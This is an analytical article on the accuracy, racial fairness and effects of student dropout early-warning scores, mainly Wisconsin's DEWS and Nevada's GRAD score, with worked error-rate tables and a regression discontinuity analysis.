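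The scores had an AUC of 0.80, meaning they ranked four in five pairs correctly, whereas Knowles's 2015 design paper had estimated 0.86. Models usually lose some accuracy between the developer's test and real use. When Perdomo and colleagues trained a new model on 80% of the same students and tested it on the other 20%, its AUC was 0.86. Their model had the advantage of learning from students in the same years, whereas DEWS applied patterns from children who had been in eighth grade at least five years earlier. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the algorithms differed and the 0.80 pools several yearly models. Still, any accuracy figure that a developer gets by splitting old records at random will probably drop by a similar amount in real use.

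The scores were less reliable as percentages, because they understated students' chances of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues call this error benign, since the order of the students was still roughly right. That is reasonable when a counselor starts with the lowest score and works up the list, but a parent who reads the score as a child's chance of graduating could be misled. Adding the same correction to every score would not remove the error, because its size differed by race.

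### Why most alarms are false

Applying these graduation rates to Wisconsin's usual mix of labels gives roughly this result for 1,000 eighth graders:

| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 932 | 68 |

The total implies that 93% graduated on time, slightly above the statewide rate of around 90%. DEWS wrongly labels 77 of the 932 graduates high-risk, a false positive rate of 8%. Those 77 make up 70% of the 110 students it flags (the false discovery rate), so most of its alarms are false. Defenders and critics of DEWS can therefore each cite an accurate error rate that supports their view.

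In the state's own validation test in 2021, 74% of the students whom DEWS predicted would not graduate on time graduated on time anyway, Feathers reported for The Markup. That is similar to the 70% in the table, though slightly worse. The test may have counted moderate-risk students as predicted non-graduates too, which would raise the table's figure to 127 false alarms out of 170, or 75%. It could also have covered different cohorts.

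A short formula separates the part of this that depends on the model from the part that depends on the population:

odds that a flagged student will not graduate = (non-graduates ÷ graduates) × (share of non-graduates flagged ÷ share of graduates flagged)

In the table, the first factor is 68 ÷ 932, or 0.07, and the second is 49% ÷ 8%, or about 6. Their product gives odds of about 0.43, which means that about three in ten high-risk labels are right. DEWS raises the odds sixfold, but they start very low. For most high-risk labels to be right, the second factor would have to be about 14.

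How often the high-risk label is right also depends on how many students get it. The label goes to 110 students, but only 68 fail to graduate on time, so even a perfect model that flagged 110 would include 42 students who graduate on time. Wisconsin could have made the label right more often by giving it to fewer students, but it would have missed more of those who don't graduate on time.

The same model's high-risk labels should be right much more often at schools where more students fail to graduate. At the five Wisconsin high schools that account for a tenth of the state's dropouts, about 30% of students do not graduate on time. If a high-risk label raised those odds sixfold, about 72% of such labels would be right. The real figure is probably lower, because some of the model's statewide accuracy comes from distinguishing weak schools from strong ones, which doesn't help to rank students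 within one school.

Some false alarms may be successes. If a school helps a flagged student who then graduates, a test like this one still counts the prediction as a false alarm. But this can't explain most of Wisconsin's false alarms. Perdomo and colleagues estimate a range for the high-risk label's effect on graduation near the cutoff. Even at the top of that range, about 12 percentage points, most high-risk students would have graduated without the label.

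The public argument about DEWS has mostly concerned false alarms, but the system also labeled more than a third of the students who did not graduate on time (25 of 68) as low-risk. A counselor who looked only at high-risk and moderate-risk students would have missed all 25.

### Predicting from the school alone

To find out how much a student's own record adds to a prediction, Perdomo and colleagues trained two new models on about 160,000 Wisconsin students and tested them on about 40,000 others. One model used all the available data. The other used only facts about the student's class, school and district, such as the cohort's size and average test scores and the district's median income and spending per pupil. The second model therefore gave all students in the same cohort the same score.

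Perdomo and colleagues then took the riskiest 11% of students from each model, to match the share whom DEWS labels high risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61% in the group chosen with all the data and 68% in the group chosen with only school and district data. In a test set of 40,000, each group has about 4,400 students, of whom roughly 1,720 in the first and 1,410 in the second would not graduate on time. Using individual data therefore identified about 300 more of these students.

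They argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If a form of help raises any student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, giving it to 4,400 students produces 220 more graduates, whichever list they come from. A five-point gain is impossible only for students whose chance is already above 95%, and nobody on the school-based list had an individual prediction above 85%.

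The conclusion depends on the assumption that help raises the graduation rate by the same number of percentage points in both groups. If help instead led one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate to do so, the list based on all the data would produce about 215 additional graduates, over a fifth more than the roughly 176 from the school-based list. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that help could also have a larger effect on students on the school-based list. These students attended school slightly more (91% of days against 88%) and had better test scores, so they may need less help to graduate. Testing these possibilities requires experiments with the help itself, because graduation records alone can't show which is correct.

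Perdomo and colleagues also call the gain in accuracy from individual data slight, which seems too dismissive. Judging by their figures, individual data raised the AUC from about 0.80 to about 0.89, a bigger change than the drop in AUC between the DEWS design paper and DEWS in use. But a model that used no data on individual students matched the AUC that DEWS achieved in practice. That comparison is somewhat unfair to DEWS, which had to predict outcomes for later cohorts and lacked the extra census and spending data.

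Targeting by school would also miss struggling students at good schools. About 10% of the students in the test set (about 4,000) were not on the school-based list even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating on time. Perdomo and colleagues reply that such students attend better-resourced schools, where staff are more likely to have time for them. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

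The comparison is most useful to a state deciding where to send money. A school-level score can't help a counselor choose among a hundred new ninth graders, because it is the same for all of them. Perdomo and colleagues respond that students at the same school mostly have similar chances, and in most Wisconsin schools their full model gave nearly everyone the same prediction. But nearly everyone graduates in most Wisconsin schools, so the predictions would bunch together near the top anyway. At a school where 30% of students do not graduate, a counselor has to decide which students need help, and a statewide AUC doesn't measure how well a score would guide that decision.

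### Simple flags and staff judgment

A machine-learned score also has to beat the checklist a school could use instead. When Knowles designed DEWS, he compared his models with the flags in a 2013 review by Alex Bowers, Ryan Sprott and Sherry Taff, *Do We Know Who Will Drop Out?* He plotted the share of non-graduates that each method catches against the share of graduates it wrongly flags. A checklist rule appears as a single point on this graph, while a score produces a curve because a school can choose any threshold for flagging students. If the point lies below the curve, the score can catch more non-graduates than the rule while wrongly flagging the same share of graduates.

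Many of the flags in the review did badly on this trade-off. On a help page, Infinite Campus advertises its commercial product, *Early Warning*, as a better predictor than the rules of thumb in the research literature. But those rules come from studies of other students, often in other cities and grades. A rule based on ninth-grade course failures, for example, uses information that doesn't yet exist for a seventh grader. A fair comparison would apply the rules and the product's score to the same students on the same date.

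In a study published by Infinite Campus, Christie and colleagues built a separate model from each type of student record and tested it on the same students as the full model, which used every type of record. The AUC was 0.914 for academic records alone, 0.852 for attendance and 0.808 for behavior, compared with 0.941 for the full model. Of the 16% of cases that the academic model ranked as riskiest, 68% had a bad outcome, compared with 72% for the full model. In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues added one kind of individual data at a time to their school-level model. Attendance helped most, followed by test scores. Adding attendance alone reduced the prediction error by about 4%, compared with roughly 10% for all the individual data combined.

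These single-topic models are much more elaborate than a checklist, so the results don't prove that a rule with two cutoffs would do as well. But the results make it likely that most of the accuracy comes from grades and attendance, which schools already watch.

There is less evidence about how well staff predict students' outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues compared DEWS with other statistical models, not with forecasts by people who knew the students. They found that larger districts used DEWS more, and suggested that small rural districts need it less because teachers there know students personally, but log-in records don't measure how accurately those teachers predict. The comparison would also depend on who makes the forecast. A score is more likely to help a high school counselor who receives the DEWS list in September, and may never have met anyone on it, than an eighth-grade teacher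 who has seen a student every day for months. A phone call to the middle school might help the counselor just as much.

### The score behind Nevada's school money

In Nevada, the accuracy of predictions directly affects how much money school districts receive. Infinite Campus uses about 70 facts about each student to calculate a "GRAD score" from 50 to 150, where a low score means high risk. The state counts the lowest-scoring fifth of students as at-risk. Nevada was the first state to put a machine-learned measure of need into its funding formula, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's school funding commission. In fiscal year 2025, districts received an extra $3,294 for each at-risk student, unless the student already qualified for English-learner or special-education funding.

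The company's own accuracy figures are very high. Christie and colleagues tested the model on about 3.2 million student-years (one student-year is one student's records for one school year). They reported an AUC of 0.941 and found that 86.5% of the tenth rated riskiest had a bad outcome. The false discovery rate for that group was therefore 13.5%, compared with about 70% for the high-risk label in Wisconsin.

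The tests of the two systems were quite different, though. Infinite Campus counted repeating a grade and expulsion as bad outcomes, as well as dropping out, so about 16% of its student-years included a bad outcome. This explains only part of the gap. If the company's system had the same error rates in a population like Wisconsin's, where about 7% of students do not graduate on time, roughly seven in ten of its flags would still be right.

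The test design probably made prediction easier in other ways. An outcome counted if it happened in the same year as the records or later. A full year of failed courses could therefore be used to predict that a student would repeat the grade at the end of that year, which is too late for an early warning. Christie and colleagues also left out students whose outcomes they did not know, including those who transferred to schools outside the company's system. Changing schools is a warning sign, so these students may be at higher risk than the rest, and their outcomes harder to predict.

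Nevada takes its count on or around October 1, when the current year's records cover only a few weeks. Infinite Campus fills the gap by blending in rates from the previous year. On its help page, the company recommends two years of data and warns that scores will shift during a district's first year with the software. It tested its model on complete school years, so its accuracy figures don't measure how well the October scores work.

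*Understanding the GRAD Score*, a later company presentation by Schaaf and Budijono, gives a slightly higher AUC of 0.947. It lists as a myth the idea that nobody can know how well the score predicts risk, and responds that the company's data science team regularly validates the model. This reasonably answers the charge that nobody checks the model, but the team works for the company that sells it.

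The presentation also mentions a separate model for kindergarten through fifth grade, which the company released in 2020. Children who were in fifth grade that spring are due to graduate in spring 2027, and younger children are due to graduate later. The company can test such a model on old records, but nobody can yet check the scores it actually gave young children against whether they graduated on time.

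The state's 2025 study does not show how accurate the predictions are. Tanner and colleagues found that 60% of at-risk students scored at the lowest level in English, compared with 26% of other students. They treat the overlap between the at-risk label and older measures of need as a sign that the algorithm finds students who need support, but a score that only identified low achievers would show the same pattern. They also argue that the GRAD score is a more precise measure than membership in a broad group, but that argument starts by "Assuming Infinite Campus's algorithm accurately identifies" a student's risk.

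They did find that the at-risk label is unstable. Between 2022–23 and 2023–24, 27% of the students who had brought in at-risk money lost that status because their scores changed, while the number who newly qualified through their scores equaled 30% of the original group. If Nevada had used automatic eligibility for free or reduced-price school meals, the figures would have been 12% and 9%. This turnover doesn't prove that the score is inaccurate, because students' lives change and small changes in score can move many students across a cutoff that depends on rank. A measure of poverty could also be steady and still predict graduation badly. Only a comparison with later graduation could show how much of the turnover reflects real changes in risk and how much is noise.

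Nevada doesn't appear to have published an independent test of that kind. In 2024 Feathers asked the state's education department for records of the score's accuracy and its performance for different groups (*Nevada Infinite Campus funding and model records*). In its replies, the department described the request as one for contracts and other agreements, and the file it named was a contract summary. The department may still hold accuracy records.

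State officials have since looked at simpler measures. The Nevada Department of Education's *At-Risk Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2025) list an analysis of separate at-risk indicators in relation to GRAD data. The department's *Commission on School Funding Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025) reports that in November the funding commission asked for work on an index with fewer variables that "simulates the GRAD score's accuracy." A simpler index would be easier to explain to districts, but if it identifies the same students as the GRAD score, it will also make the same mistakes. To match the GRAD score's accuracy, the state first has to measure that accuracy by comparing the scores with whether students graduated.

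*WestEd, APA present performance addendum showing higher funding, mixed early academic outcomes* (2025), an AI-written account of an October 2025 commission meeting, reports that 24% of at-risk students graduated in one cohort and 63% in the next. The number of students labeled at-risk more than doubled between the two cohorts. If the figures are right, the label meant something very different from one year to the next, and neither rate is a dependable measure of the score's accuracy.

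Nevada may now have the data to test the predictions properly. Students who were in ninth grade in 2022–23, the first year in the 2025 study, were due to graduate in spring 2026, and Schaaf and Budijono say the software keeps every yearly score. The state could compare the October 2022 scores with who graduated, school by school, and check whether a short list of absences and failed courses would have predicted graduation as well.

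A test of how well a deployed system predicts new students' outcomes would be worth more than another model with a high accuracy figure. *Beyond Grades* (Rodríguez-Ortiz, Santana-Mancilla and Anido-Rifón, 2026) reports that a model trained on 4,230 student-course records from the University of Colima in Mexico accounts for 98% of the variation in outcomes such as missing assignments and exam performance. The model that Perdomo and colleagues retrained on Wisconsin's data accounts for 18% of the variation in who graduates on time. Predicting coursework within a semester from the same students' online activity, as the Mexican model does, is much easier. The Mexican result shows what a model can extract from past records, but doesn't establish how well a deployed system predicts new students' outcomes. The Wisconsin study, published as a conference paper in 2025, does test a deployed system,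 but its outcome data end in 2021.

### Testing a score against what staff know

An accurate score can still add nothing if it mostly flags students whom staff were already worried about. To find out, researchers would have to record what staff think before they see any scores. Clune and Knowles came close to this in Wisconsin when they compared the DEWS lists with the schools' own, but they did not follow the students who were on only one list to see who graduated.

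A study can test whether a risk score adds to a counselor's judgment by following the students who appear on only one of two lists. Suppose a counselor lists the 20 ninth graders who worry her most, and a researcher seals the list. A second list contains the 20 students with the highest risk scores, and 12 students are on both. If five of the eight students only on the score's list fail to graduate on time, and only one of the eight only on the counselor's list does, the score has identified students she missed. A difference between two groups of eight at one school could easily be due to luck, so the study would need many schools. It should also include a third list based on a simple rule, such as absences and failed courses, because the rule might give schools the same information for less money.

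Staff would have to work without the scores during the study. Otherwise they might help flagged students, and correct warnings would then look like false alarms. Withholding scores is hard to defend where they clearly benefit students, but Wisconsin schools have had no DEWS scores since the state's Department of Public Instruction withdrew them in October 2023. The state could calculate scores for research without showing them to anyone, and ask a sample of counselors and eighth-grade teachers for their own forecasts.

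Graduation takes four years to observe, but ninth-grade credits would provide a preliminary result after one. If the students identified only by the score do about as well as their classmates, the counselor doesn't need the score.

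## Whether errors fall unequally on different groups

In 2021 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction checked whether DEWS made more mistakes about some racial groups than others. According to Feathers's 2023 investigation for The Markup, the system's false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for White students. The underlying rates are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the 42-point gap is, say, 47% against 5% or 92% against 50%.

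Perdomo and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite pattern. They compared eighth graders' DEWS scores with their later graduation, and White students were more likely to graduate than non-White students with the same score. Among students whose real graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of about 35 and non-White students had scores of about 60. DEWS therefore understated these students' chances by about 45 points if they were White and 20 if they were non-White.

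In another example from the same research, 92% of White students with a score of 63 graduated on time, compared with 81% of students of color with a score of 68. A counselor who starts with the lowest scores would reach the White students first, although the students of color were more than twice as likely not to graduate on time (19% against 8%). Low-income students and students with disabilities also ranked behind better-off and non-disabled students who had the same actual risk.

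In the department's analysis, Wisconsin's DEWS appears too harsh on Black students. Perdomo and colleagues, however, found that its scores understated the risk for students of color relative to White students. Part of the difference could come from how students were grouped, because Perdomo and colleagues combined Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial students into one non-White category. But both findings can be true of the same students.

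### How both findings can be true

The example below has two groups of 1,000 students each. Their graduation rates are close to those of White and Black students in Wisconsin in 2019–20 (just over 94% and 75%), but the numbers of flags are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 940 | 750 |
| Did not graduate on time | 60 | 250 |
| Flagged | 60 | 400 |
| Flagged, but graduated on time | 45 | 240 |
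| False positive rate | 45/940 = 5% | 240/750 = 32% |
| False discovery rate | 45/60 = 75% | 240/400 = 60% |

The system wrongly flagged almost a third of the successful students in Group B, compared with one in twenty in Group A (the false positive rate). But its flags are less reliable for Group A, where three in four are wrong (the false discovery rate).

The two rates diverge because the system flags 40% of Group B and only 6% of Group A. Flagging so many Group B students inevitably includes many who will graduate, even though a flag in Group B is more likely to be right than one in Group A. The finding by Perdomo and colleagues is of the same kind as the false discovery rate, because if White students graduate more often than others with the same score, a flag on a White student is more likely to be a false alarm.

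It therefore matters which rate the department calculated. The Markup described it as the false discovery rate. Its *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* reports that when DEWS predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. Feathers said much the same in a television interview, PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023).

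The 42-point gap between Black and White students is very unlikely to be a gap in false discovery rates, the share of flagged students who graduate. About 75% of Black students graduate, and if the labels contain any information about them, the rate among those flagged must be lower. A 42-point gap would then put the White rate below 33%, and the Hispanic rate, 18 points higher, below 51%. Because the state's overall rate is an average of the groups' rates, it could reach the actual 74% only if nearly every flagged student were Black. A White rate below 33% also conflicts with the calibration results, in which even White students with scores around 35 graduated about 80% of the time.

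A gap of 42 points in the false positive rate is quite possible, so the department almost certainly calculated the difference in percentage points. If it did, the system must have flagged at least 42% of the Black students who went on to graduate on time, and at least 18% of the Hispanic students who did, because the rate for White students can't be less than zero.

The department could settle the question by publishing, for each group, how many flagged and unflagged students did and did not graduate on time. In a public records request (*DEWS and CCREWS district data*), Feathers asked for the number of students of each race at each risk level, by district, from 2012 to 2021. The department supplied these counts but blacked out groups smaller than 20. The counts show only how the system rated students, so calculating either error rate would also require data on who graduated.

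### Why the rates cannot all be equal

A state might hope to build a system with the same error rates for every group. When the groups graduate at different rates, it can't equalize all of them, for a reason that a short formula makes plain:

false positive rate = (non-graduates ÷ graduates) × (false alarms ÷ correct flags) × (share of non-graduates flagged)

This gives 5% for Group A (60/940 × 45/15 × 15/60) and 32% for Group B (250/750 × 240/160 × 160/250).

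Suppose the state rebuilds the system so that in both groups 60% of flags are false alarms and 64% of non-graduates get a flag. Group B's figures don't change, so its false positive rate stays at 32%. Group A's becomes 60/940 × 1.5 × 0.64, or about 6%, which is still far lower. As long as the two groups have the same false discovery rate and the same share of non-graduates flagged, Group B's false positive rate will be 5.2 times Group A's, because its ratio of non-graduates to graduates is 5.2 times as high.

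The state could equalize the false positive rates by lowering Group B's to 5%, but only if the system flagged no more than 37 of the group's 750 students who will graduate on time. Even if half of all flags were correct, compared with 40% now, the system would flag only about 74 students and miss 213 of the 250 who won't graduate on time.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a more general version of this in 2016. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal graduation rates or the predictions are perfect. Better data can reduce every kind of error, but it can't remove the conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect.

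Any system that flagged Black and White students in Wisconsin by the same standard of risk would have had somewhat different false positive rates for the two groups, though without the rate for White students nobody can say how much of the 42-point gap this explains. The ranking problem was avoidable, because scores can match real graduation rates in every group even when those rates differ widely. When Perdomo and colleagues trained new models on Wisconsin's data, the predictions were well calibrated overall and for non-White, low-income and disabled students. Their models had an easier test than DEWS did, but the result suggests that the state could have fixed much of the problem.

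### When a false alarm does harm

In the worked example, the system incorrectly flags 240 students in Group B. Whether this wrongs them depends on what the school does with the flags.

The department meant the label to get students help, but some schools have used the predictions for other purposes. The Markup reports that middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" program, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A student chosen by mistake could miss regular lessons, and if the false positive rate among Black students were high, many of them could miss lessons this way.

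If a flag is mainly a burden, the false positive rate is a sensible measure of unfairness, and Group B is clearly worse off. If a flag is mainly a benefit, the comparison is less clear. The system misses 75% of the students in Group A who will not graduate on time (45 of 60), compared with 36% in Group B (90 of 250). But unflagged students in Group B have a 15% chance of not graduating on time, compared with 5% in Group A, so a school that offers nothing to unflagged students leaves more need unmet in Group B.

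When help is scarce, the order of the list matters more than any of these totals. A counselor who starts with the lowest scores and has one mentoring place left would give it to a White student with a score of 63 rather than a student of color with a score of 68, even though the second student's real risk is higher. Perdomo and colleagues say it is unclear whether DEWS widened graduation gaps, because that depends on how strictly schools followed the ranking and whether the help worked.

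The remedies for the two complaints conflict. To reduce the false positive rate for Black students, the state would have to flag fewer of them. To correct the ranking, it would have to raise White students' scores relative to those of students of color, which would lower the false positive rate for White students and widen the gap. To choose sensibly between these remedies, Wisconsin would first have to decide, and then check, whether a high-risk label helps or harms students.

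### The same split among college students

Research on college students shows the same split. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023) used a national survey that followed people who were tenth graders in 2002. Its models predicted which of those who attended a four-year college would earn at least a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high school graduation. The data covered 15,244 students and 27 commonly used predictors, including grades, family background and features of the student's high school. The main results leave out students with missing information. The researchers trained each model on 80% of the students, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged the results over 30 random divisions.

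The models made correct predictions for 77% of students overall. The first two rows below show the errors of one model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The last row is approximate because it is calculated from those errors and each group's degree rate.

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree earners predicted to fail (false positive rate) | 19% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
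| Non-earners predicted to succeed | 33% | 28% | 65% | 73% |
| Students predicted to fail who earned a degree (false discovery rate) | 26% | 34% | 47% | 37% |

Gándara and colleagues emphasize the first row, which shows that the model more often wrongly predicted failure for Black and Hispanic students who succeeded. (They call these errors false negatives because their models predict success instead of risk.) They are right to focus on this error if a college uses such predictions in admissions, one of the uses the paper mentions. But predictions of failure were wrong for nearly half of the White students who received them, compared with about a quarter of the Black students who did. If the college used the predictions to offer advising, it would miss about two-thirds of the White students who needed it and one-third of the Black students who did.

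Gándara and colleagues recognize that a model with unequal predictions isn't necessarily unjust, since it could, for example, be used to direct more financial aid to students from disadvantaged groups. Their study measures the errors of models they built, so it can't show what colleges do with real predictions. The results for Black and Hispanic students also varied more across different splits of the data, because the survey included fewer of these students.

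Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, tested two models on data from Virginia's community colleges. The first predicted whether a student would pass a course with a C or better. They trained it on 4.4 million course enrollments and tested it on about 754,000 from 2019. The second predicted whether a student would complete a degree or certificate within six years, and they tested it on about 62,600 students. Neither model used race.

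As in Wisconsin, Bird and colleagues found that the direction of the bias depended on the measure. Judged by false positive rates, their models seemed too pessimistic about Black students, as earlier studies had concluded about such models. But at the same predicted score, Black students passed their courses less often than White students, so the course model was too optimistic about Black students compared with White ones. If colleges had offered help to the 30% of enrollments with the lowest scores, 53.8% of the White students selected would have passed anyway, compared with 47.2% of the Black students.

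To estimate how much this mattered, they removed the flagged White student with the highest score, added the unflagged Black student with the lowest score, and repeated the swap until flagged students in both groups passed at the same rate. For the course model's list of the riskiest tenth of students, the swaps increased the number of Black students by 23% and reduced the number of White students by 14%, raising Black students' share of the list from 14.1% to 17.3%.

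That figure probably overstates the problem. Suppose the scores were perfectly calibrated, with every flagged White student at 0.6 and the flagged Black students split evenly between 0.6 and 0.4. The White students on the list would pass at a rate of 60% and the Black students at 50%, even though every score was correct. The swapping procedure would still add Black students until the pass rates matched. Bird and colleagues show that White students had higher pass rates within narrow bands of scores, so the course model was miscalibrated. But the size of the correction reflects both that miscalibration and the fact that more Black students had very low scores.

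The gap also depended on the cutoff for flagging students as at risk. In the 2023 paper, the bias in the degree model was nearly four times as large for the riskiest tenth of students as for the riskiest half. The journal version, *Are algorithms biased in education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2025), reports that it was more than five times as large, and that the course model showed the reverse pattern. A college that tests for bias at one cutoff and then uses another could easily miss the bias.

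In Virginia, the bias seemed to depend on how much the colleges knew about each student. It was more than twice as large for first-time students, who had no college record yet, as for returning ones. Two common explanations for such gaps were tested by giving Black students more weight in the training data and by building separate models for particular courses or programs, but neither change made much difference. Bird and colleagues suggest that the information colleges routinely collect predicts success less well for Black students, and that collecting better information could help.

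There is less evidence about commercial software. Feathers, in *Major universities using race high impact predictor student success*, reported that more than 500 universities used the risk scores in EAB's Navigate, and obtained totals by group from four large public universities. EAB trained a separate model for each client, using two to ten or more years of data on that university's own students. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops Race from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) reports that the software rated Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of White students.

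Those ratios compare how often students in each group are flagged, not how often the flags are wrong. If Black students at a university left without a degree twice as often as White students, an accurate model would also flag them more often, and the gap in flags would depend heavily on the cutoff. In the worked example above, Group B's flag rate is almost seven times Group A's, yet flags on Group B are more reliable. The ratios do show which group would be affected more if advisers used high scores to talk students out of difficult majors. EAB's scores lend themselves to that use because they estimate a student's chance of dropping out if they stay in their chosen major.

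### Race as an input

DEWS used each student's race, as did the EAB models at nearly all the universities The Markup examined. Race was a "high impact predictor" at several of these universities. Texas A&M removed race as a predictor after the investigation. People who defend including race usually argue that it makes predictions more accurate. Feathers told PBS Wisconsin that some researchers on early-warning systems still take this view, while others think a small gain in accuracy isn't worth building past discrimination into a model.

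The best direct test showed little or no gain. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) studied 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students at a large American public university. Their models used records from a student's first term to predict whether the student would have left a year after enrolling. One version used 58 variables, while another left out gender, underrepresented racial or ethnic minority status, high financial need and first-generation college status. They trained both versions on earlier entrants and tested them on students who entered in fall 2018.

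For residential students, the model was right 83.9% of the time and identified 54.1% of those who dropped out, with or without the four attributes. For online students, accuracy was 75.8% with the attributes and 75.6% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing the attributes also hardly changed the gaps in accuracy between groups, so it did not make the predictions fairer.

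Including the attributes shifted the risk ranking slightly, in a direction that critics of race-based prediction might not expect. Residential students from underrepresented minorities moved an average of 23 places toward lower risk, while other residential students moved 13 places toward higher risk. Yu and colleagues take this as a reason to include the attributes, but it is a weak one, because the list had 14,275 names and such small shifts changed hardly anyone's final prediction.

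Race may also have made so little difference because dropout rates at this university varied little by race. In the residential test group, 16.8% of underrepresented minority students dropped out, compared with 13.7% of others. The gaps in Wisconsin's 2022 on-time graduation rates were larger, with The Markup reporting 94% for White students, 82% for Hispanic students and 71% for Black students. Yu and colleagues note that protected attributes might matter more where inequalities are larger.

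In Wisconsin, however, race was closely tied to other data in the model. Using only data about schools and districts, Perdomo and colleagues could predict whether a student was White or non-White with an error rate of 17%, compared with 25% for always guessing the larger group. Adding race to a model that already included a student's school and district improved its predictions less than adding attendance, test scores or discipline records. DEWS also used the share of non-White students in each cohort, which would have stayed in the model if the state had removed only the student's own race. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* makes the same point about colleges, where family income, school district and neighborhood can all reveal information about race even when race is not an input.

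Removing race guarantees that two students of different races with the same records, in the same school, would get the same score. For people who object to the state treating a child's race as a warning sign, as Newton and Townsend did, this is the main point, whether or not the average error changes.

Leaving race out of a model can make its ranking less accurate for the group that critics of using race want to protect. Suppose that among students with a certain record, 84% of White students and 74% of Black students graduate on time, because Black students more often face obstacles that the school doesn't record. A model without race might give them all a score of 80. This benefits the Black students if a low score leads to stigma, because their scores understate their risk. But if a low score leads to extra help, it puts them at a disadvantage, because they get the same priority as White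 students who need the help less.

The effect of using race as a predictor is hard to predict. When Bird and colleagues added race to the Virginia course model, or built separate models for Black and White students, the calibration gap shrank without any meaningful loss of accuracy. In the degree model, the same changes widened it. The same researchers built both models from the same colleges' records, with similar predictors. Requiring all early-warning systems to include race, or forbidding them to, would therefore have given one of the two models a larger calibration gap.

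DEWS used race as an input and was still badly calibrated by race, so including race does not guarantee good calibration. The model that Perdomo and colleagues trained only on school and district data was well calibrated for non-White students, although it did not use any individual student's race. Perdomo and colleagues recommend that agencies correct calibration gaps while training the model, using methods that adjust scores until they match real outcomes within each of many groups.

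Other corrections aim to equalize error rates instead of calibration. Gándara and colleagues tested four. One gave extra weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups, which barely helped. The most effective built a fairness requirement into the training itself. It narrowed the gaps for Black and Hispanic students and lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points. None of the four removed the gaps entirely. A college would also have to check whether such a correction makes the model miss more students who need help, because a model can produce fewer false alarms about Black students simply by flagging fewer of them.

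A developer needs to know students' race to make or test any of these repairs. A state that stops using race to calculate the scores should therefore keep it in the audit data, so that it can check whether the scores are wrong more often for some racial groups than for others.

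## Whether flagged students do better

Wisconsin students with a high-risk label graduated on time less often than other students. This doesn't show whether the label helped or harmed them, because they were already less likely to graduate. To measure a label's effect, researchers need to estimate how the same students would have done without it. They can compare students who barely got the label with students who barely missed it, or randomly choose which schools get an early-warning system.

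### Comparing students on either side of the cutoff

With the usual margin of error, the state's threshold of 0.785 put the cutoff for the high-risk label at a score of 0.755. Whether a student scored 0.754 or 0.756 was close to luck, but only the first score brought the label. Perdomo and colleagues used this to estimate the label's effect, a method called regression discontinuity:

1. They kept only eighth graders whose score plus margin was within 0.01 of 0.785, so those with scores of about 0.745 to 0.765.
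2. They checked that students on the two sides were alike. Attendance, race, family income and disability were similar, and scores did not bunch on one side, as they might if someone had been moving students across the cutoff.
3. They fitted a straight line to the graduation results on each side, because students with slightly higher scores should graduate slightly more often whatever their label.
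4. They measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

As an equation, this is:

graduation = *a* + *T* × label + *b* × distance + *c* × distance × label

Graduation is 1 if the student graduates on time and 0 otherwise. Label is 1 for high risk and 0 for moderate risk, and distance is how far the student's score plus margin lies from 0.785. The terms with *b* and *c* set the slopes of the two lines. *T* is the jump at the cutoff, the estimated effect of the label.

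Perdomo and colleagues repeated the analysis at the cutoff between low and moderate risk. They also tried bands half as wide and twice as wide around the high-risk cutoff.

| Change of label | Students | Effect on on-time graduation (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high, half the band | 952 | +5.7 | −4 to 15.5 |
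| Moderate to high, twice the band | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large. Perdomo and colleagues compare it to the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But all four intervals include zero, so the label may have had no effect. They consider the results insensitive to the width of the band, and the conclusion does stay the same, but doubling the width halves the estimate.

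The study was too small to detect a modest benefit. Judging by the width of the main interval, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was nearly 10 points or more. To have the same chance of detecting a 3-point effect, it would have needed about ten times as many students near the cutoff, or roughly forty years of Wisconsin eighth graders.

At a 75% confidence level, the interval for the high-risk label is 0.8 to 8.7 points, which excludes zero. A state could reasonably rely on evidence this strong when deciding whether to keep a nearly free tool, but it would probably need better evidence to defend its use of race in court.

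The same estimates suggest that the label is unlikely to have lowered on-time graduation by more than about two points for students near the cutoff, which is some evidence against a strong self-fulfilling prophecy. But this is a net effect, so stigma could have hurt some students while help benefited others. The comparison students were also labeled, as moderate risk, so the estimate doesn't include any harm that both labels cause.

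The label did not clearly help the students the state most wanted to reach more than it helped others. The estimated effect was 1.8 points for students of color, 2.8 for low-income students and about zero for girls, compared with 4.8 overall. These figures imply effects of roughly 9, 12 and 8 points for White, better-off and male students. The intervals for the smaller groups extend about ten points either way, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

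### Limits of the comparison

The estimate applies to students near the cutoff, whose chances of graduating were fairly good. It can't show how the label affected a student with a score of 0.35.

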